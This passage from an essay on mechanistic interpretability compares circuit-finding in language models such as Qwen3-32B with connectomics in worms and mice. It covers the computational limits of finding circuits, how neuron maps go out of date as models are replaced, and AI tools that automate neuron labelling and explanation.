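The Chinchilla study is encouraging because Lieberum's team did not have to search through the roughly 10¹¹¹ ways to choose 45 of the model's 5,200 components. They could measure each component's direct effect on the answer and keep those with the largest effects. Ranking components this way works when their effects roughly add up, but fails when they cancel, as they do in the six-part network. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of ordinary MLP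 neurons can be as sparse as those made of dictionary features, which also suggests that real circuits are more manageable than the worst case.

Adolfi and colleagues are less hopeful. They accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easy, but think the evidence so far is against it. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites work in which a standard method found markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrased the prompts. Hadad and colleagues found that tiny changes to an input could stop an ordinary circuit from matching the full network. They used verification software to produce circuits that provably match the network throughout a range of inputs, but in standard vision models, not large language models.

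Researchers can probably find useful circuits for many behaviours, but they will often be unable to show that a circuit is the smallest or only one, or that it is correct on untested inputs. This limitation matters most for safety, because a developer may need to know that a model has no second circuit for a dangerous behaviour.

The practical limits are much looser for artificial networks, though. Ramaswamy observed that most of the animals biologists study have more neurons than seconds of life. A mouse with a two-year lifespan lives about 63 million seconds and has about 70 million neurons, so at one experiment per second nobody could silence each neuron even once. A computer that tests 100 short prompts a second could silence each of Qwen3-32B's neurons in under five hours. A thousand such computers could test every pair in about five months, but testing every group of three would take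 them more than 200,000 years. Fast experiments therefore help a great deal in studying single neurons and pairs, but much less in studying larger groups.

The complexity results are also relevant to the fourth premise, that population-level methods yield more understanding for the same effort. Finding a direction that separates honest from dishonest prompts is an easy problem by the standards of those results. Some of the advantage of population-level methods may come from researchers using them to answer easier questions, which is a good reason to use them when an easy question is enough.

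### Maps that go out of date

A worm that hatches today has the same neurons as the ones Thomson sliced, so the 1986 diagram is still useful. AI developers replace their models every few months. Qwen3-32B's technical report appeared in May 2025. Qwen3.5-27B was out by September 2026 and, according to *QuLoC* (2026), has 17,408 MLP units per layer instead of Qwen3-32B's 25,600. Qwen3.8-27B was out by November, and 48 of its 64 layers use a different kind of attention, according to *Coordinated Mixed-Precision KV Cache Quantization for Efficient LLM-based Multi-agent Systems* (2026). A list of what each neuron in Qwen3-32B does can't be applied directly to either newer model, because the units do not correspond one to one.

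Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-32B* page lists a feature dictionary from May 2026, a year after the model's technical report. The site also has separate dictionaries for three generations of Google's Gemma models. Researchers have been making a new map of this kind for each generation of models.

Remaking the labels is affordable. At Choi's rate, labelling Qwen3.5-27B's 1.1 million neurons would cost about $51,000. An explanation is harder to replace because it may take months of work, and the developer may retire the model before the explanation is finished.

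This matters less if similar features and circuits appear in different networks, as Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020, because researchers could then use an old map as a guide to a new model and check only the differences. Otherwise, each map is mainly useful for testing methods and general claims, such as whether most neurons have a single function. Such a map can still be worth funding. Few people fund worm research to predict what worms will do, and the worm's map has been useful partly because biologists learned from it about mapping other animals.

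Results from population-level methods can also go out of date, since a direction found in one model may not work in the next. But finding it again may take only a few dozen examples, so less work is lost.

### What AI can take over

In connectomics, the price per neuron fell when software took over the tracing and people only had to correct it. AI systems are now taking over labeling in a similar way, and newer methods go beyond describing the texts that activate a neuron. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several AI agents to give a neuron with several meanings a separate explanation for each. *ADAG* (2026) uses a model to describe what activates a part of an attribution graph and, separately, what that part contributes to the output, which would help with cases like the pronoun feature. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) builds descriptions from the weights themselves.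 On 150 randomly chosen neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, these descriptions did better than two existing kinds in nearly every comparison. Biologists can't do this for a biological neuron, because a connectome doesn't contain the neuron's weights.

Checking an artificial neuron's label is harder than checking a traced biological neuron. A proofreader who doubts that two fragments belong together can look at the original images, and there is a right answer. Researchers have no such image to check a label against, so they test how well it predicts when the artificial neuron activates. EleutherAI gave a language model only a feature's label and asked it to write new sentences that should activate the feature. For a significant fraction of the labels, the sentences failed to activate it. The label may have missed something, or the model may have written poor sentences.

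Researchers have also begun to automate explanation. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) identifies small groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that are both necessary and sufficient for its predictions at certain points in a text. Another AI model then uses up to 100 examples of Llama's predictions with and without a group to describe what the group does and what happens when it is missing. These descriptions are much closer than a list of labels to what Chalfie's team produced for the touch circuit, and no person has to run each experiment. But each description covers only one group's effect on the next word. Someone still has to work out how large numbers of groups combine to produce a program or determine whether a model follows an instruction.
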